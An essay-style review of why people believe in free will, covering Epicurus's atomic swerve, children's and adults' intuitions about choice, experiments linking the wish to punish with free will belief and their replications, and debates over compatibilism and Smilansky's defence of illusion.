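If Bobzien and Frede are right, people held one another responsible as far back as records go, but the belief that to choose freely, a person must be able to choose differently in identical circumstances came much later, from philosophers arguing with Stoics. According to *A Companion to Free Will* (Campbell, Mickelson and White 2023), the word "determinism" entered the debate only in the nineteenth century. This history is a weak reason to doubt that people have always believed in undetermined choice, because the surviving texts are mostly by philosophers and poets, and other people may have held beliefs that nobody wrote down.

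### Epicurus's swerve

Epicurus, who died in 270 BC, is the usual example of a philosopher who invented a mechanism to save a belief. He thought that everything consists of atoms moving through empty space, as Democritus had taught, but he added that atoms sometimes swerve very slightly for no reason. The fullest account of this is a poem by his Roman follower Lucretius (1916), in *De Rerum Natura*, written in the first century BC. Lucretius gives two arguments. One is that without swerves all atoms would fall side by side like raindrops, so they would never collide and nothing would ever have formed. The other is about free will:

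1. If every motion arose from earlier motions in a fixed order, living things would have no free will.
2. But they do have it. When the starting gates open, racehorses can't leap forward as quickly as they want to, because the movement has to spread from the heart through the body. And a man whom someone shoves from behind can pull himself up.
3. Nothing comes from nothing, so this power must come from the atoms.
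4. So atoms must have a source of motion besides their weight and their collisions, and this is the swerve.

Keršys (2022), in *Epicurus’ Swerve and the Randomness Objection to Free Will*, emphasises that Lucretius argues from free action to the swerve. Lucretius was following Epicurus's rule that we should reason from what we perceive to what we can't. In that sense the belief clearly came before the mechanism. Andrew Pyle, quoted in *Lucretius on Chance, Necessity and Free Will*, says that people in antiquity ridiculed the swerve as a "mere subterfuge".

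We can often reasonably infer a hidden cause from something we can see. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier worked out from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and astronomers found Neptune close to where he predicted. In 1859 he proposed another unknown planet to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it. He had good reason both times, because Uranus and Mercury had strayed from their calculated paths.

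Lucretius's horses would have behaved in the same way if earlier events had fixed what they wanted. He was right that moving differs from being pushed, but the Stoics, who were determinists, would have agreed. He had evidence for free action in a sense that didn't require the swerve, and he made the swerve hard to test by saying it was too small to see. Cicero reports that the sceptic Carneades thought the Epicureans could have defended voluntary movement without the swerve.

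The argument from collisions adds little support for the swerve. The swerve would explain collisions as well as free will, but collisions need that explanation only because Epicurus assumed that atoms naturally fall straight down at equal speeds. If some atoms had always been moving sideways, they would have collided without swerving.

Scholars disagree about how the swerve was meant to produce free action. Elizabeth Asmis and Jeffrey Purinton think that atoms in the mind swerve at the start of each voluntary act. Keršys, like Anthony Long and David Sedley, thinks that swerves only keep the future open, and that the deliberating mind decides what happens. In *Did Epicurus Discover the Free-Will Problem?*, Bobzien finds no evidence that swerves played any part in decisions. She thinks Epicurus held that a person's state of mind fully determines what they do, and that he used the swerve to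 explain how people can gradually change their beliefs and character instead of remaining as nature and their surroundings made them. If she is right, Epicurus didn't invent the swerve to save free, undetermined choice, because he didn't believe in it.

Keršys thinks Epicurus relied mainly on two other arguments: that everyone perceives free action, and that determinism refutes itself. According to the second, someone who says everything happens of necessity can't criticise a person who disagrees, because by his own account the disagreement was necessary too. This argument is weak, because a determinist can criticise people in the expectation that it will change their minds, without thinking they deserve blame for being wrong.

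Modern libertarians who appeal to quantum physics are in a better position than Epicurus, because physicists proposed undetermined events in the 1920s for reasons that had nothing to do with free will. But many philosophers would keep their belief in free will whatever physicists found. Potter and colleagues quote John Martin Fischer, a compatibilist, who thinks our view of ourselves as free and responsible should survive a discovery that determinism is true. Peter van Inwagen has said that if scientists proved determinism, he would give up his argument that it rules out free will rather than his belief in free will.

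### What young children say

Children believe that people can do otherwise years before anyone tells them about atoms or the laws of nature. In experiments Shaun Nichols published in 2004, children saw a person reach into a box and touch the bottom, and a ball roll to the bottom of a box. They tended to say that the person could have done something else and that the ball could not. Nichols also described a pot of water that boiled and a girl who decided to steal a sweet, and asked whether each event had to happen if everything in the world had been the same up to that moment. Children were more likely to say that the water had to boil than that the girl had to steal.

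Nichols concluded that children think people cause their own actions and that nothing earlier settles what they choose. But in his first result, the children could equally have meant that the person would have done something else if she had wanted to, which is true of her and not of the ball. His second question rules this reading out if the children understood that they had to hold the whole history of the world fixed, including what the girl wanted. Adults often fail to do that.

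Other researchers have compared free choices with constrained ones. Kushnir, Wellman and Chernyak tried to separate children's ideas about choice from their ideas about desires, outcomes and constraints in *Preschoolers' Understanding of Freedom of Choice*. In 2015 Tamar Kushnir, Alison Gopnik and colleagues published five experiments with four- and six-year-olds. Four-year-olds said that they or someone else could have done otherwise when nothing prevented it. They denied it when the alternative was physically impossible, or when the person had been held back or hadn't known about the alternative. But only the six-year-olds thought that people could act against their desires. A four-year-old would say that Ted could have stayed on the sofa if he had wanted to, but not that he could have stayed there while wanting the beer.

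The four-year-olds' view closely resembles Hume's definition of liberty. The six-year-olds' view adds self-control, which need not involve indeterminism either, since a child can resist one desire because of another, such as wanting to please her mother.

In *How Universal Are Free Will Beliefs?*, Wente, Bridgers and colleagues (2016) asked 67 Chinese four- and six-year-olds about acting against one's desires and compared their answers with those of the American children. In both countries, the older children thought people had more choice. But the Chinese children were less likely than the Americans to say that people could stop themselves from doing what they wanted. This difference suggests that children learn part of the belief from the people around them, although they could also be learning something true about self-control.

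### What adults mean by free will

Most adults say that people have free will, but they may not mean what philosophers mean. In *Folk Conceptions of Free Will*, Lam and Yeung (2025) reviewed 36 psychological studies with 10,176 participants. In one of them, Andrew Monroe and Bertram Malle asked 180 American students to explain in a few lines what having free will means. About 65 per cent mentioned choice, 33 per cent mentioned doing what one desires, and 29 per cent mentioned being free from constraints. None mentioned indeterminism or uncaused choices. When Monroe and Malle asked 39 other people what an organism or a robot would need to have free will, 81 per cent said the ability to choose and 28 per cent said a soul.

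People answer differently when researchers ask directly about souls and determinism. David Wisniewski and colleagues surveyed 900 people in the United States and 900 in Singapore.

| Percentage who agreed | United States | Singapore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People have free will | 82 | 85 |
| Determinism is true | 31 | 59 |
| Free will requires an immaterial soul | 77 | 83 |
| Both a compatibilist and an incompatibilist definition of free will | 86 | 92 |

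At least 44 per cent of the Singaporeans must have believed in both free will and determinism, since 85 and 59 per cent add up to 144. The last row suggests that most people in both countries have no settled view on whether the two are compatible.

Lam and Yeung conclude that people ordinarily think of free will as the ability to choose according to one's goals, without coercion and reasonably free of constraints. Their evidence is mostly American, and only one study used a language other than English. They also left out experimental philosophy, where researchers have tested most directly whether people think determinism rules out free will.

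The results there conflict. In a 2005 study by Eddy Nahmias and colleagues, participants read about a supercomputer that deduces everything that will happen from the state of the world and the laws of nature. Twenty years before Jeremy is born, it predicts that he will rob a certain bank, and it is never wrong. About 76 per cent said Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will, and similar majorities said he acted freely in versions where he saved a child or went jogging. But 67 per cent said he could have done otherwise when he robbed the bank, compared with 38 per cent when he saved the child and 43 per cent when he went jogging, although the computer's prediction was equally certain each time.

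In a 2007 study, Nichols and Joshua Knobe described two universes to participants. In Universe A, whatever happened before completely causes everything, including people's decisions. Universe B is the same except that people's decisions don't have to happen as they do. More than 90 per cent of participants said our universe is more like B. One group was asked whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible, and 86 per cent said no. But when another group read about a man in Universe A who burns down his house to kill his wife and children so that he can be with his secretary, 72 per cent said he was fully responsible.

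One explanation is that people want to blame the murderer. Clark, Winegard and Baumeister (2019) defend a version of this in *Forget the Folk*, but they also report that in studies that checked whether participants understood determinism, between 10 and 60 per cent did not. Dylan Murray and Nahmias think that many people take determinism to mean that their thoughts and wishes have no effect on what they do. Anyone who reads Universe A that way will rightly reject it, because Ted's wish for a beer did affect what he did.

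The preference for Universe B also appears outside the United States. Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues found in 2010 that most participants in the United States, Hong Kong, India and Colombia thought that our universe is indeterministic and that determinism rules out moral responsibility. Ivar Hannikainen and colleagues found more variation in a 2019 survey of 5,268 people in twenty countries. American, European and Middle Eastern participants attributed more free will to someone who was the ultimate source of an action, but this mattered much less to Asian participants. Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues doubt that "free will" means the same thing in different languages.

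Ordinary people seem to have two beliefs. They are confident that they make choices, and they have evidence of this whenever they compare options and pick one. Most also agree, when a researcher asks, that their decisions don't have to happen as they do. They rarely mention this second belief unprompted, and they often forget what follows from it when they judge a particular person. If they had evidence for it all along, that evidence must come from the experience of choosing.

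### The experience of choosing

Descartes thought our freedom to give or withhold assent was so evident that it must be one of the first ideas innate in us. Modern libertarians have tried to say exactly what is evident. In *Has the Self “Free Will”?* (1957), the Scottish philosopher C. A. Campbell relied on moral temptation, when someone's strongest desire conflicts with what he thinks he ought to do. Campbell held that a person in this position can't help believing that it is entirely up to him, here and now, whether he makes the effort to resist. Campbell thought an observer who can see only the person's character and circumstances will miss this, so we should trust the person making the effort.

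Timothy O'Connor wrote in 1995 that it seems to him that he produces his decisions himself in view of his reasons, rather than his reasons causing him to act. It also seems to him that he could have decided differently, unconditionally. If O'Connor is right, people have always had evidence for agent causation, and the theory only describes what they already knew.

Other people don't all report the same experience. In a 2004 study, Nahmias and colleagues asked participants to recall a difficult decision and say what they had in mind when they thought "I could have chosen otherwise". About 35 per cent meant that they could have done so with everything at that moment exactly the same, while about 62 per cent meant that they could have done so only if something had been different, such as their desires or the considerations that occurred to them. But when Oisín Deery, Matt Bedke and Nichols described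 determinism to participants in 2013, most said that their experience of being able to do otherwise did not fit it.

The two studies asked different questions, but both required people to compare how a choice had felt with an abstract description. That is already a kind of theorising, not just a report of the feeling. People who misunderstood determinism as the view that their wishes make no difference would have been right to say that that view didn't fit their experience.

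### Knowing our acts but not their causes

Spinoza accepted that people feel free and tried to explain the feeling without assuming they are free. In the *Ethics* (1677), he wrote that people think they are free because they know what they do but not what causes them to do it. In a letter, he imagined a stone that becomes conscious while flying through the air. It knows it is trying to keep moving but doesn't know that a hand threw it, so it believes it moves because it wants to. Moauro (2023), in *Spinoza on Freedom, Feeling Free, and Acting for the Good*, points out that Spinoza distinguished the feeling from the belief. Someone who accepts all his arguments may feel as free as before.

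Ignorance of causes can't be the whole explanation. Someone who doesn't know what caused her headache doesn't conclude that nothing did. Spinoza also has to explain why we feel that we could have done something else.

Moauro describes an answer that Galen Barry found elsewhere in the *Ethics*. Suppose someone sometimes has breakfast at home and sometimes at a café. When he thinks of breakfast, his mind alternates between the two, because he can't picture himself doing both at once. He mistakes this alternation in his mind for a fact about breakfast, that it could happen in either place. Similarly, Ted pictures himself at the fridge and then on the sofa, and takes the alternation as a sign that both futures are open.

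In Moauro's reading, Spinoza thought that we are also wrong to believe that we want things because we judge them good. He thought our appetites move us, and we call the things we want good afterwards. This would be a problem for compatibilists as well, since they need Ted's judgements to influence what he does, though they don't need him to know what causes those judgements.

Nichols has a different explanation of why headaches and choices seem so unlike. We expect to find the causes of a decision, but not of a headache, by looking inward. When Ted looks for what made him get up, he finds his thirst, the game and some pleasant memories, and none of them seems to have forced him. He assumes he would have noticed any other cause, so he concludes that nothing determined his decision.

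People are wrong to assume that they would have noticed whatever caused their choices. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who had chosen the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but about 40 per cent chose the one furthest right and only 12 per cent the one furthest left. When Nisbett and Wilson asked for their reasons, none mentioned position, and almost all denied that it could have affected them. If a shopper can miss a cause like that, Ted can hardly rely on noticing every cause in his brain. Nichols's explanation also fits the children, who could reach the same conclusion in the same way without anyone teaching it to them.

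### Whether experience could reveal an open choice

Suppose there are two Teds, and earlier events determined the choice of only one of them. If both would have the same feeling, neither could use it to work out which Ted he is. Similarly, if a thermometer reads 20 degrees in every room, its reading is no evidence that this room is at 20 degrees, even if it happens to be right.

A libertarian may object that this argument would also rule out sight as evidence of fridges, since someone dreaming of a fridge could have the same visual experience as someone looking at one. But we know roughly how a fridge produces the experience of seeing it, and we can check by touching it or asking someone else. Nobody has explained how the lack of a sufficient earlier cause could produce a feeling, and we can't check by introspection whether there was such a cause.

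Agent causalists could say that Ted is aware of exercising a power, as Reid thought, rather than of a lack of causes. This seems a better description of what choosing is like. But it doesn't imply that his choice was undetermined if, as Franklin argued, people could cause their own choices in a deterministic world.

The feeling of openness may come from not yet knowing what one will do. Tim O'Keefe, a scholar of Epicurus, defends an account of deliberation along these lines. Keršys replies that we deliberate because we perceive real alternatives and feel no compulsion to choose one. But Ted can tell that nobody is pushing him and that he will get a drink if he goes to the fridge, and both are true whether or not the state of the world in 1900 settled his choice.

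## Whether people believe in free will because they want to

Friedrich Nietzsche thought that people believe in free will because they want to punish one another. In a passage from 1889, he wrote that the doctrine of the will was "invented essentially for the purpose of punishment" (quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *New study*, 2018). On this account, its inventors were already looking for someone to blame, and they declared everyone free because only a free person could be guilty. Nietzsche suspected priests in particular, who wanted the right to punish for themselves or for God.

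The history doesn't support him very well. The Greeks punished killers centuries before any surviving text defines freedom as the ability to choose differently in identical circumstances, so they didn't need to invent that idea in order to punish people.

Nietzsche may still have been right about a motive that people have now. In *Motivated free will belief*, Clark, Winegard and Shariff (2019) suspect that this motive has become more common as societies have become more humane and more careful about who deserves punishment. Someone who is angry with an offender, and thinks that only free people deserve punishment, has a reason to want the offender to have been free. Ted's flatmate has this reason if he wants to shout at Ted but thinks it wrong to shout at people for what they can't help.

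### Experiments on the wish to punish

Clark, Luguri and colleagues (2014), in *Free to punish*, tested this idea in five studies. In the first, some participants read about a corrupt judge and others read about a job search. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Free will beliefs and motivation to punish*, everyone then rated statements such as "People have complete free will" on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who had read about the judge agreed more strongly, which indicated a stronger belief that people in general have free will. Psychologists call this free will belief and distinguish it from free will attribution, the judgement that a particular person acted freely.

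In the second study, the researchers found evidence that the desire to punish caused the rise. The third study took place in a real university course. Some students got an email about a cheat sheet found after their last test, while others got one about an upcoming class activity. Students who thought a classmate had cheated agreed more strongly with statements supporting free will and recommended harsher punishments for cheating.

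The fourth study measured belief indirectly. People who had read about immoral behaviour thought less of research that argued against free will. The fifth study compared countries and found that people believed more strongly in free will where crime and homicide rates were higher. This is the weakest of the five results, because countries with many murders differ from safer ones in wealth, religion and much else.

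In other surveys, reported in *Free will beliefs predict attitudes toward unethical behavior and criminal punishment* (Martin, Rigoni and Vohs, 2017), people who believed more strongly in free will supported harsher punishment of criminals, whether their country's government was honest or corrupt. They were also less tolerant of unethical behaviour, but only in countries with honest governments.

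Walton, Kirkland and Bastian (2026), in *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries*, asked 8,917 people to rate from 1 to 7 how much someone deserved punishment for minor wrongs, such as keeping too much change or driving away after denting a parked car. Participants whose belief in free will was one standard deviation above their country's average gave ratings about 0.11 points higher. The same difference in how much religion mattered to them was associated with ratings 0.18 points higher. Countries where people believed more strongly in free will were not reliably more supportive of the death penalty.

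These surveys fit Nietzsche's idea, but they would give the same results if believing in free will made people more willing to punish. The second study of 2014 has a similar weakness, because the researchers controlled who read about an immoral act but not who wanted to punish it. The story might have strengthened readers' belief in free will for some other reason, and that belief might then have made them want a harsher punishment.

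Clark's doctoral dissertation, *A motivated account of free will belief*, reports further studies that make a motive more plausible. Participants thought wicked historical figures had more freedom of choice than admirable ones. Reading about an immoral act strengthened their belief in free will only when the victims were good people. In two more studies, believing more strongly in free will eased the distress people felt about punishing others, as we would expect if the belief helps them justify punishment.

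At most, such experiments show that the wish to punish strengthens an existing belief. They can't show that it created the belief, as the Oxford Uehiro Centre's article points out. Young children believe that people can do otherwise even when there is nothing to blame anyone for, as in Nichols's experiment with the box. Clark and colleagues themselves accept that the experience of choosing also supports the belief.

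### Attempts to repeat the results

Monroe and Ysidron repeated two of the 2014 experiments exactly and a third closely, and published the results in 2021. Participants again said that someone who behaved immorally had more free will than someone who did something neutral. But reading about immoral behaviour did not make them believe more strongly that people in general have free will. The entry in FORRT's replication database, *Free to punish*, lists the outcome as "mixed".

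An earlier paper suggests why the two results might differ. In *This Isn't the Free Will Worth Looking For*, Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) found that people's moral judgements depended on whether they thought the particular person could choose, not on their general beliefs about free will. If so, an angry flatmate has a motive to think that Ted acted freely, but he gains little by deciding that everyone acts freely.

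Clark, Winegard and Shariff answered with 14 new studies of 4,014 people, which consistently found both effects. They had registered their plans for seven of these studies in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing the analysis that gives the result they want. They also combined all the existing data in three meta-analyses. They measured each effect as a correlation, *r*, which would be 0 if reading about a bad act made no difference and 1 if it completely determined the answers.

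| Studies included | Effect on attributions to the particular person | Effect on belief about people in general |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Comparison with a neutral act | 0.30 | 0.14 to 0.16 |
| Comparison with another bad act | 0.05 | 0.04 to 0.06 |
| Long questionnaire that mixes free will with other topics | not reported | 0.04 |
| Shorter questions soon after the story | not reported | 0.09 to 0.28 |

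The overall figure for attributions comes from 22 comparisons with 7,619 participants, and the one for general belief from 27 comparisons with 8,100. If we pick one person who has read about a bad act and one who hasn't, a correlation of 0.25 means that the first will give the higher rating about 64 per cent of the time. For 0.13 the figure is about 57 per cent, and for 0.04 it is about 52 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

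Clark and colleagues think Monroe and Ysidron found no effect on general belief because they used the long questionnaire. Perhaps participants had calmed down by the time they reached the questions about free will. If so, the experiments measured a passing reaction, which would not explain why most people believe in free will when they are not angry with anyone.

Short, immediate questions may also give larger effects because participants who have just read about a crime guess what the researchers expect them to say about free will. *Does reading an anti-free will text affect beliefs related to free will*, a registered report from 2026, ran into this problem when trying to weaken the belief. It measured beliefs some time after participants had read a text against free will, and no longer found an effect over time when participants were kept from connecting the two sessions. Nobody has shown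 that guessing explains the 2014 results, and the study of cheating students is less open to this objection because the email looked real. But it would not take much guessing to produce an effect as small as 0.13.

Clark and colleagues became more cautious in the published version, *Motivated Free Will Belief* (2021), where they say that much of the evidence seems to support their theory but is "not dispositive". That seems right for general belief in free will. The rise in attributions of free will is much better established, since their critics found it too and disagree only about its cause.

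### Whether a bad act is evidence of free choice

Suppose a hundred people order coffee at a café. Ninety-nine pay, and one walks out without paying. We learn little about the ninety-nine, because nearly anyone would have paid. The man who walked out must have cared more about keeping his money than about the rule, and the café did not make him do it, since everyone was in the same situation. We can sensibly conclude that his act was more clearly his own choice than theirs, without being angry with him.

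Monroe and Ysidron think attributions of free will rise because people expect others to follow norms, and infer from a violation that the person strongly wanted to do what he did. If they are right, any unusual act should seem freer than an ordinary one, even if nobody wants to punish it. In their last experiment they found this for good and merely strange acts as well as bad ones.

In eight studies by Clark and colleagues, participants rated the bad acts as no more unusual than the comparison acts, but the bad acts still raised judgements of free will. So unusualness can't be the whole explanation. Monroe and Ysidron's results with strange acts show that the wish to punish can't be the whole explanation either. The comparisons between two bad acts don't help to decide between the theories, because both acts violate norms and make people want to punish, so both theories predict a small difference.

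The evidence from good acts is also ambiguous. Clark, Shniderman and colleagues (2018), in *Are morally good actions ever free?*, found that people attribute more free will to good acts than to neutral ones, though less than to bad ones. A wish to praise would explain this, but so would generous acts being unusual. Judgements of free will for good acts were associated with how unusual the act was, how much willpower it took and whether rewarding it would be useful. For bad acts, they were most strongly associated with outrage, the desire to punish and the seriousness of the crime. This supports a motivated explanation for bad acts, although outrage and judgements of free will may both result from seeing how bad an act was.

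A better test would keep the act the same and change only how people feel about it. In 1992 the psychologist Mark Alicke described a driver who speeds home and causes an accident. Participants thought the driver had more control over the accident if he was hurrying to hide cocaine from his parents than if he was hurrying to hide a present for them. We can judge his character from his reason for speeding, but not how well he could steer or brake.

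Everett, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Political differences in free will belief are associated with differences in moralization*, used political loyalties in a similar way. American conservatives tend to believe more strongly in free will than liberals do. Everett and colleagues thought that this was partly because conservatives condemn more things, so that, as the British Psychological Society describes the hypothesis, people first decide whom to blame and then how free he was. They tested it in several ways:

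- In a sample of 14,707 people, the difference in belief was linked to conservatives' stronger conviction that people should be held responsible for bad behaviour.
- When conservatives and liberals thought an act equally wrong, they attributed the same amount of free will to the person who did it.
- When conservatives thought an act less wrong than liberals did, they attributed less free will.
- In four further studies, conservatives and liberals made different judgements about the same act depending on who had done it.

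The third result shows that conservatives don't simply see more freedom everywhere. But a person who thinks an act is wrong also thinks it violates a norm, so Monroe and Ysidron could have predicted both the second and third results. They would find the last result harder to explain. Still, people often have different expectations of their own side and the other, and may sincerely think that the same act means something different depending on who does it. Psychologists have a similar dispute about judgements of intention. In *Reply to Quillien*, Gervais, McKay and colleagues (2025) accept that such judgements can have several causes, so researchers should not read them directly as signs of moral preference.

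A motive should be easier to detect in people's general belief in free will than in their attributions of free will to particular people. If a judge takes bribes, we learn something about that judge but almost nothing about whether human beings have free will, so a rise in general belief would be hard to justify as an inference. But this effect is small, depends on the questionnaire and did not appear in the replications. The motive theory has strong evidence only for the effect on attributions, which has another good explanation.

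An experimenter could distinguish between the two explanations by satisfying some participants' wish to punish. They would read about a thief who has already spent five years in prison, while the others would read about the same thief before his trial. The evidence that he stole freely is the same in both stories. If the first group judged him less free, a wish to justify punishment would be the most likely reason.

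### Reasoning backwards from responsibility

An experiment in the 2018 paper comes close to this. The researchers gave 234 people a passage about research against free will. Every version described the same research, but the conclusion an invented academic drew from it varied: that people are not responsible for their everyday behaviour, that nobody should praise them for good behaviour, or that nobody should punish them for bad behaviour. If participants judged the research more harshly when the conclusion was about praise or punishment, they can't have been reacting to new information about anyone's desires.

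But they may have reasoned that murderers deserve punishment, that this research implies otherwise, and that something must therefore be wrong with the research. This is a valid and common form of argument. A traveller who comes to a river that isn't on her map rightly concludes that the map is wrong. Someone who argues this way may be wrong that murderers deserve punishment, but she doesn't have to want it to be true. Peter van Inwagen defends free will with the same kind of reasoning.

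Few of these experiments measure the difference between being sure that people are responsible and wanting them to be. The dispute over compatibilism also depends on that difference.

### Whether compatibilists want to save responsibility

A critic may suspect that compatibilists hold their view to avoid giving up blame. Clark and colleagues tested this suspicion on ordinary people in the seven studies of *Forget the Folk*. They compare questions about free will with questions about soul mates. A 2011 poll found that 73 per cent of Americans under 45 believe in soul mates, but a philosopher who asked them whether soul mates require immaterial souls would probably learn more about romance than about metaphysics.

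In the first study, 106 students read that people have free will and sometimes deserve blame. Half then read that all behaviour is the inevitable result of earlier events, and the other half read that it isn't. All the students were then asked whether behaviour could be inevitable if people have free will. About 44 per cent of those who had read about determinism said yes, compared with 21 per cent of the others. Clark and colleagues think that reading about determinism threatened the first group's belief in responsibility, so those students decided that free will and inevitable behaviour were compatible. But only 41 per cent of that group answered correctly when asked whether, on the deterministic view, a person's decision was certain.

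In the second study, 370 students read either that people's behaviour is inevitable but follows from their own thoughts and desires, or that people can choose among different actions. The researchers expected concrete cases to affect mainly the first group, because the people described to the second group already had all the freedom that responsibility could need.

| Percentage who said that responsibility, blame or praise made sense | Behaviour is inevitable | People can choose differently |
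| --- | --- | --- |
| People in general | 34 | 71 |
| A man who murdered his wife | 42 | 86 |
| A man who gave 90 per cent of his salary to a cancer centre | 55 | 79 |

The cases of the murderer and the donor raised the figures in both groups by about the same amount, contrary to the researchers' prediction. People seem readier to hold a particular man responsible than to hold people in general responsible, whether or not determinism threatens his responsibility.

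The third study contradicted the theory more clearly. Clark and colleagues asked 356 students whether free will and determinism are compatible, and varied which of the two the students had to assume first. They predicted that students who first assumed determinism would be more likely to say the two were compatible, in order to preserve free will, especially if the example was a robbery. In the robbery version, 21 per cent of the students who first assumed determinism said the two were compatible, against 42 per cent of those who first assumed free will. When the example was a man eating pasta, the order made no difference. The researchers suggested afterwards that people might give whichever answer they thought most likely to protect free will. That may be so, but if the theory fits either result, this result is not evidence for it. When they repeated the robbery version with 192 students,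 the figures were 21 and 27 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance.

Their fourth study was better designed. Participants who read an argument that people could be morally responsible even without free will were then less inclined to think free will is compatible with determinism. The argument removed a reason for wanting free will but had no bearing on whether determinism rules it out. This is the paper's most direct evidence that a motive affects compatibilist answers. In the remaining studies, people who believed in immaterial souls tended to say that even souls were compatible with scientific determinism, and participants judged information about the abilities of apes and monkeys in a way that favoured human free will.

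Adina Roskies and Shaun Nichols found in 2008 that people were much more likely to say that free choice and responsibility were possible in a deterministic universe if it was our own than if it was some other universe. Clark and colleagues take this as a sign that people want to keep blaming one another. It could also be reasoning backwards from responsibility. Consider these three claims:

1. People are responsible for some of what they do.
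2. Determinism is true.
3. If determinism is true, nobody is responsible for anything.

The three claims can't all be true. Someone who is sure that people in our universe are responsible, and is asked to suppose that determinism is true here, should conclude that determinism doesn't rule out responsibility. If she is asked to suppose only that determinism is true of an imaginary universe, she can say that nobody there is responsible. Her answers look inconsistent, because whether determinism rules out responsibility can't depend on the universe, but each is a sensible response to the question she was asked.

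The same reasoning may explain a pattern among philosophers. Nichols counted the twenty major philosophers of the early modern period and found that none of those who rejected determinism was a compatibilist. He suggested that determinists adopt compatibilism in order to keep moral responsibility. But a philosopher who believes in responsibility has to give up only one of two other claims, that determinism is true or that it rules out responsibility. These philosophers kept the claim they were convinced of and gave up the other. Those who already rejected determinism had no conflict for compatibilism to resolve.

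The pattern doesn't hold for every philosopher since. David Lewis wrote in 1981 that he was a compatibilist but not a determinist, so he was not defending compatibilism to save responsibility in the world as he believed it to be. Many compatibilists today have no firm view about determinism, and it is hard to see what they would be trying to save, unless they want their belief in responsibility to be safe whatever physicists discover. Some, such as John Martin Fischer, do want that, but wanting it doesn't weaken the arguments for compatibilism.

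### Disbelief as an excuse

People may also have reasons to want free will not to exist. *The value of believing in free will*, a 2008 paper by Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler, opens with Jean-Paul Sartre's remark that we are always ready to "take refuge in a belief in determinism" when our freedom weighs on us or we need an excuse.

Psychologists have evidence for something similar. In *Self-serving beliefs about science*, Cruz and Mata (2024) asked people whether science could explain moral and immoral things that they or others had done. Participants rather doubted that it could, except when they thought about their own wrongdoing. Two further studies suggested that they liked scientific explanations of their own wrongdoing because these pointed to causes outside their control. In Cruz and Mata's *The spirit is noble, but the flesh is corrupt* (2025), people said that behaviour from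 someone's soul was more likely to be moral than behaviour from the brain. Clark's dissertation fits this too, since people attributed more free will after thinking about others' immoral acts, but not after thinking about their own.

Here too, the difference could be just a matter of information. Ted knows that he had slept badly and that the football had distracted him when he took the beer, and his flatmate doesn't, so it would be reasonable for Ted to give those causes more weight. But he also knows more than anyone else about what was on his mind when he did good things, and Cruz and Mata's participants were less ready to accept a scientific explanation of good actions than of bad ones. A wish to avoid blame explains this better than extra knowledge does.

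None of this is evidence that free will sceptics are looking for an excuse. Cruz and Mata measured what people think science can explain, and someone can say that stress made him shout without denying that people have free will. If Ted used scepticism to escape blame for taking the beer, he would also have to give up, to be consistent, the beliefs that he deserves credit for his achievements and that the burglar who took his television deserves to suffer. Someone who only wanted an excuse would do better to believe in free will and make an exception for himself, which is roughly what the participants did.

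Scepticism has other attractions. Schopenhauer held that we can do what we want but can't choose what we want, and Albert Einstein wrote that this doctrine had been a constant consolation to him and a source of tolerance. Aaron Walton reports in Rationale that giving up free will can reduce shame and hatred. Someone who already thinks prisons are cruel may also welcome an argument that no prisoner deserves to suffer. Reversing Nietzsche's suspicion, we could say that such people deny free will because they want to forgive. Psychologists have found less experimental evidence for this motive than for the wish to punish, mainly because they have seldom looked for it.

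### Temperament and training

Even philosophers, whose job is to examine arguments, can believe in free will because they want to. William James described himself doing this. In 1870, while he was depressed and afraid that he had no control over his life, he read the French philosopher Charles Renouvier and then wrote in his diary, "My first act of free will shall be to believe in free will." He didn't claim to have found a proof.

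Few philosophers are as frank, and most are probably unaware of any such influence. Adam Feltz and Edward Cokely reported in 2009 that extraverts were more likely to say that someone in a deterministic world acted freely and was responsible. In 2011 they and Eric Schulz found the same difference even among people who had done well on a test of knowledge of the free will debate, so training in philosophy does not seem to remove it. Extraversion has no obvious connection with whether determinism rules out free will, so at least some of the disagreement must come from something other than the arguments. That influence need not be a wish. Extraverts may pay more attention to the social side of a story, such as who hurt whom, and this could make the robber's guilt more vivid to them than the laws of physics.

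Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that changing the order in which philosophers read moral examples affected their judgements at least as much as it affected other people's. Clark and colleagues mention a possible explanation from research on political reasoning, which is that people who know more about a subject are sometimes more biased because they are better at finding arguments for what they already think. The order effect is not itself motivated reasoning, though, since nobody wants the second example to be worse than the first.

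Religion may matter more than personality. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, philosophers who believed in God were much more likely than others to be libertarians. A Christian philosopher has reason to want libertarianism to be true, because it would help explain why God allows people to do terrible things. God could not have given them this kind of freedom and also ensured that they used it well. But the same philosopher may believe in God on other grounds and infer that people must have free will if God is to judge them justly. The belief in free will would then rest on another belief rather than on a wish, and anyone challenging it would have to start with the belief in God.

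## What the belief does for those who hold it

If people believe in free will because they need to, those who lose the belief should lose something else along with it. Philosophers and psychologists have suggested several needs, and each leads to a prediction:

- People want to feel in control of their lives, so someone who stops believing in free will should feel more helpless and try less hard.
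- People want credit for what they achieve, so a disbeliever should take less pride in herself, and believers should be quick to claim free will for themselves.
- People want their lives to have a point, so a disbeliever should find life less meaningful and less satisfying.
- People want a moral order in which everyone has reason to behave and wrongdoers deserve what they get, so a disbeliever should behave worse and care less about punishment.

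### Smilansky's defence of illusion

The philosopher Saul Smilansky thinks that libertarian free will doesn't exist and that it is lucky most people believe in it. In *Free Will and Illusion* (2000), he agrees with Galen Strawson that nobody can be ultimately responsible for what he is like. He also agrees with compatibilists that an ordinary thief differs from a kleptomaniac and that a decent society must treat them differently. But he thinks this difference looks shallow to anyone who remembers that the thief didn't make himself.

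Smilansky fears what would happen if everyone did keep it in mind. An official who thought no prisoner deserved to be in prison might be less horrified by the idea of jailing an innocent man to prevent a riot. Ted could look back on taking the beer as something that was always going to happen, and feel no remorse. A woman who gave up her career to nurse her father might come to see her sacrifice as a matter of luck, like having good eyesight. Smilansky thinks humanity is "fortunately deceived", and he sees no need to spread the illusion because most people already have it.

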